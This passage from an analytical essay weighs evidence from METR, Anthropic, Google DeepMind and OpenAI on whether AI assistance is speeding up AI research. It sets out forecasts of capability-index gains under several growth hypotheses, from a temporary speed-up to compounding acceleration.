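Davidson took METR's findings as stronger evidence for early automation of AI research than for a runaway loop, because a runaway loop requires each step to be strong enough while the supply of chips stays fixed. Smarter models must provide more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must make the models smarter.

He changed his mind most about how much labour smarter models provide. Anthropic's models advanced by about two years' worth of ordinary progress on its internal index, and he would have expected much less extra labour from that than they apparently provided. This is also why he now expects full automation sooner, since the systems are closer to it than he had thought and are improving faster.

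Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can do much without extra chips. Some economists hold that when one input speeds up and another doesn't, the slower one limits overall progress. The most extreme version of that view implies that Anthropic couldn't have sped up as it did. In the first version of his argument, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that METR's result "rules out" strong versions of this view. Six days later he said only that it counts against the most extreme one. The versions he finds more plausible put the limit at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test them. It also doesn't test whether some new algorithms work only in larger training runs. If many do, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

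He updates only slightly on how much a given amount of research effort improves the models. His reasoning is that anyone who doubts that AI provided the extra labour still has to explain why progress sped up. If neither hiring nor experiment compute grew unusually fast, each unit of research must have achieved more than before, which also makes a runaway loop more likely. However, other readers of METR's report have pointed to growth in both hiring and experiment compute.

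Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration also matters less for the next few years than it may seem. Davidson expects full automation of that research to make progress two or three times faster even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating.

### Google's steady index and OpenAI's task counts

If AI assistance can double the pace of progress, other leading developers should notice a similar speedup, since their models are about as capable. A month before METR's report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for a new model, stated that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also stated that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

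The main evidence comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), which reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. So if programming isn't what limits progress, a company can hand most of it to AI without improving its models any faster.

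The company's message soon changed. In an interview that appeared on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors. The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the report, because AI could contribute a great deal without the pace rising if other sources of progress are shrinking. The pace may also have changed in the seven or eight weeks between the report and the interview. But an executive's remark is weak evidence compared with an index, and Google hasn't published a new figure that would show a break.

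OpenAI has published more detail, but about a different quantity, which is how often its agents complete research tasks without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

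These figures imply a growth rate if success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, with a $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length would then mean that the 50% time horizon grew four- to sixfold in seven months, doubling every three to four months. This rate, which comes from real work, is close to METR's on its own test tasks. It seems to conflict with Naam's finding of slow growth in OpenAI's horizon, but he compared the 80% horizons in June and October, and much of the gain may have come before June. Some of the rise in success may also come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

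OpenAI's data show AI taking over more research work, but they don't show the models improving faster as a result. They also cover only two dates, too few to show whether the takeover is speeding up. The uneven success rates suggest why giving AI more of the work needn't quickly lead to faster progress. When agents handle monitoring well but serving code badly, researchers have to wait for the serving code. The three companies' evidence therefore conflicts less than the headlines suggest. AI does a large and growing share of the work at all three, but only Anthropic has reported a large effect on the pace of progress, and its explanation is the one outsiders can't check.

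### The next twelve months

A doubled slope at one company is about what one would expect from either a lasting change of rate or the first year of a continuing acceleration. As with the time horizons, the data up to October barely distinguish the two hypotheses, but their forecasts for the following year differ more. By dprkay's reading of the chart, METR's steeper trend line rises about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which puts the old rate at about 15. The table gives the forecast under each hypothesis for October 2026 to October 2027.

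| Hypothesis | Gain on the index | Pace at the end, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up was temporary | 15 points | The same |
| AI's help stays at its present level | About 23 | 1.3 times |
| New constant rate | 29 | 1.9 times |
| Each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last | About 33 | 2.7 times |
| Every two old years' worth of progress doubles the pace | About 50 | About 6 times |

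The second row uses the example in which staff and experiment compute each double every year. The fourth starts from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR's interval for the speed-up implies a standard error of about 5 points a year. If next year's measurement is equally precise, it should easily distinguish a new constant rate from the compounding that Cotra describes. A gain of 45 points would be about a hundred times more probable under compounding than under a constant rate. But the 10% rule that shaped AI 2027 differs from a constant rate by only 4 points, and a gain of 33 would favour that rule over a constant rate by a Bayes factor of only about 1.4. One more year of this index can therefore refute the explosive forecasts, but it can't settle whether doubling times are gently shrinking. The index may also become less reliable, since METR notes that Anthropic's models are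 close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

Other evidence could help identify the cause. If AI assistance drives the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should rise again some months after its staff get each stronger model. dprkay guesses at a delay of three to six months for improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's slope should also steepen a second time, and Google DeepMind's index should rise above its steady trend, as their own agents become good enough to speed up development. If late adoption of reinforcement learning was the main cause, all three companies should continue on their present trends.

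Under the second outcome, each company's trend would be a piecewise exponential, with the break at a different date. Several new breaks at companies that adopted reasoning models years ago would be hard to explain unless AI were helping with development. dprkay suspects that this may already have begun at Anthropic, with progress running at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reaching about 2 times only recently. A series of exponentials, each faster than the last, would amount to superexponential growth. dprkay also says the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.
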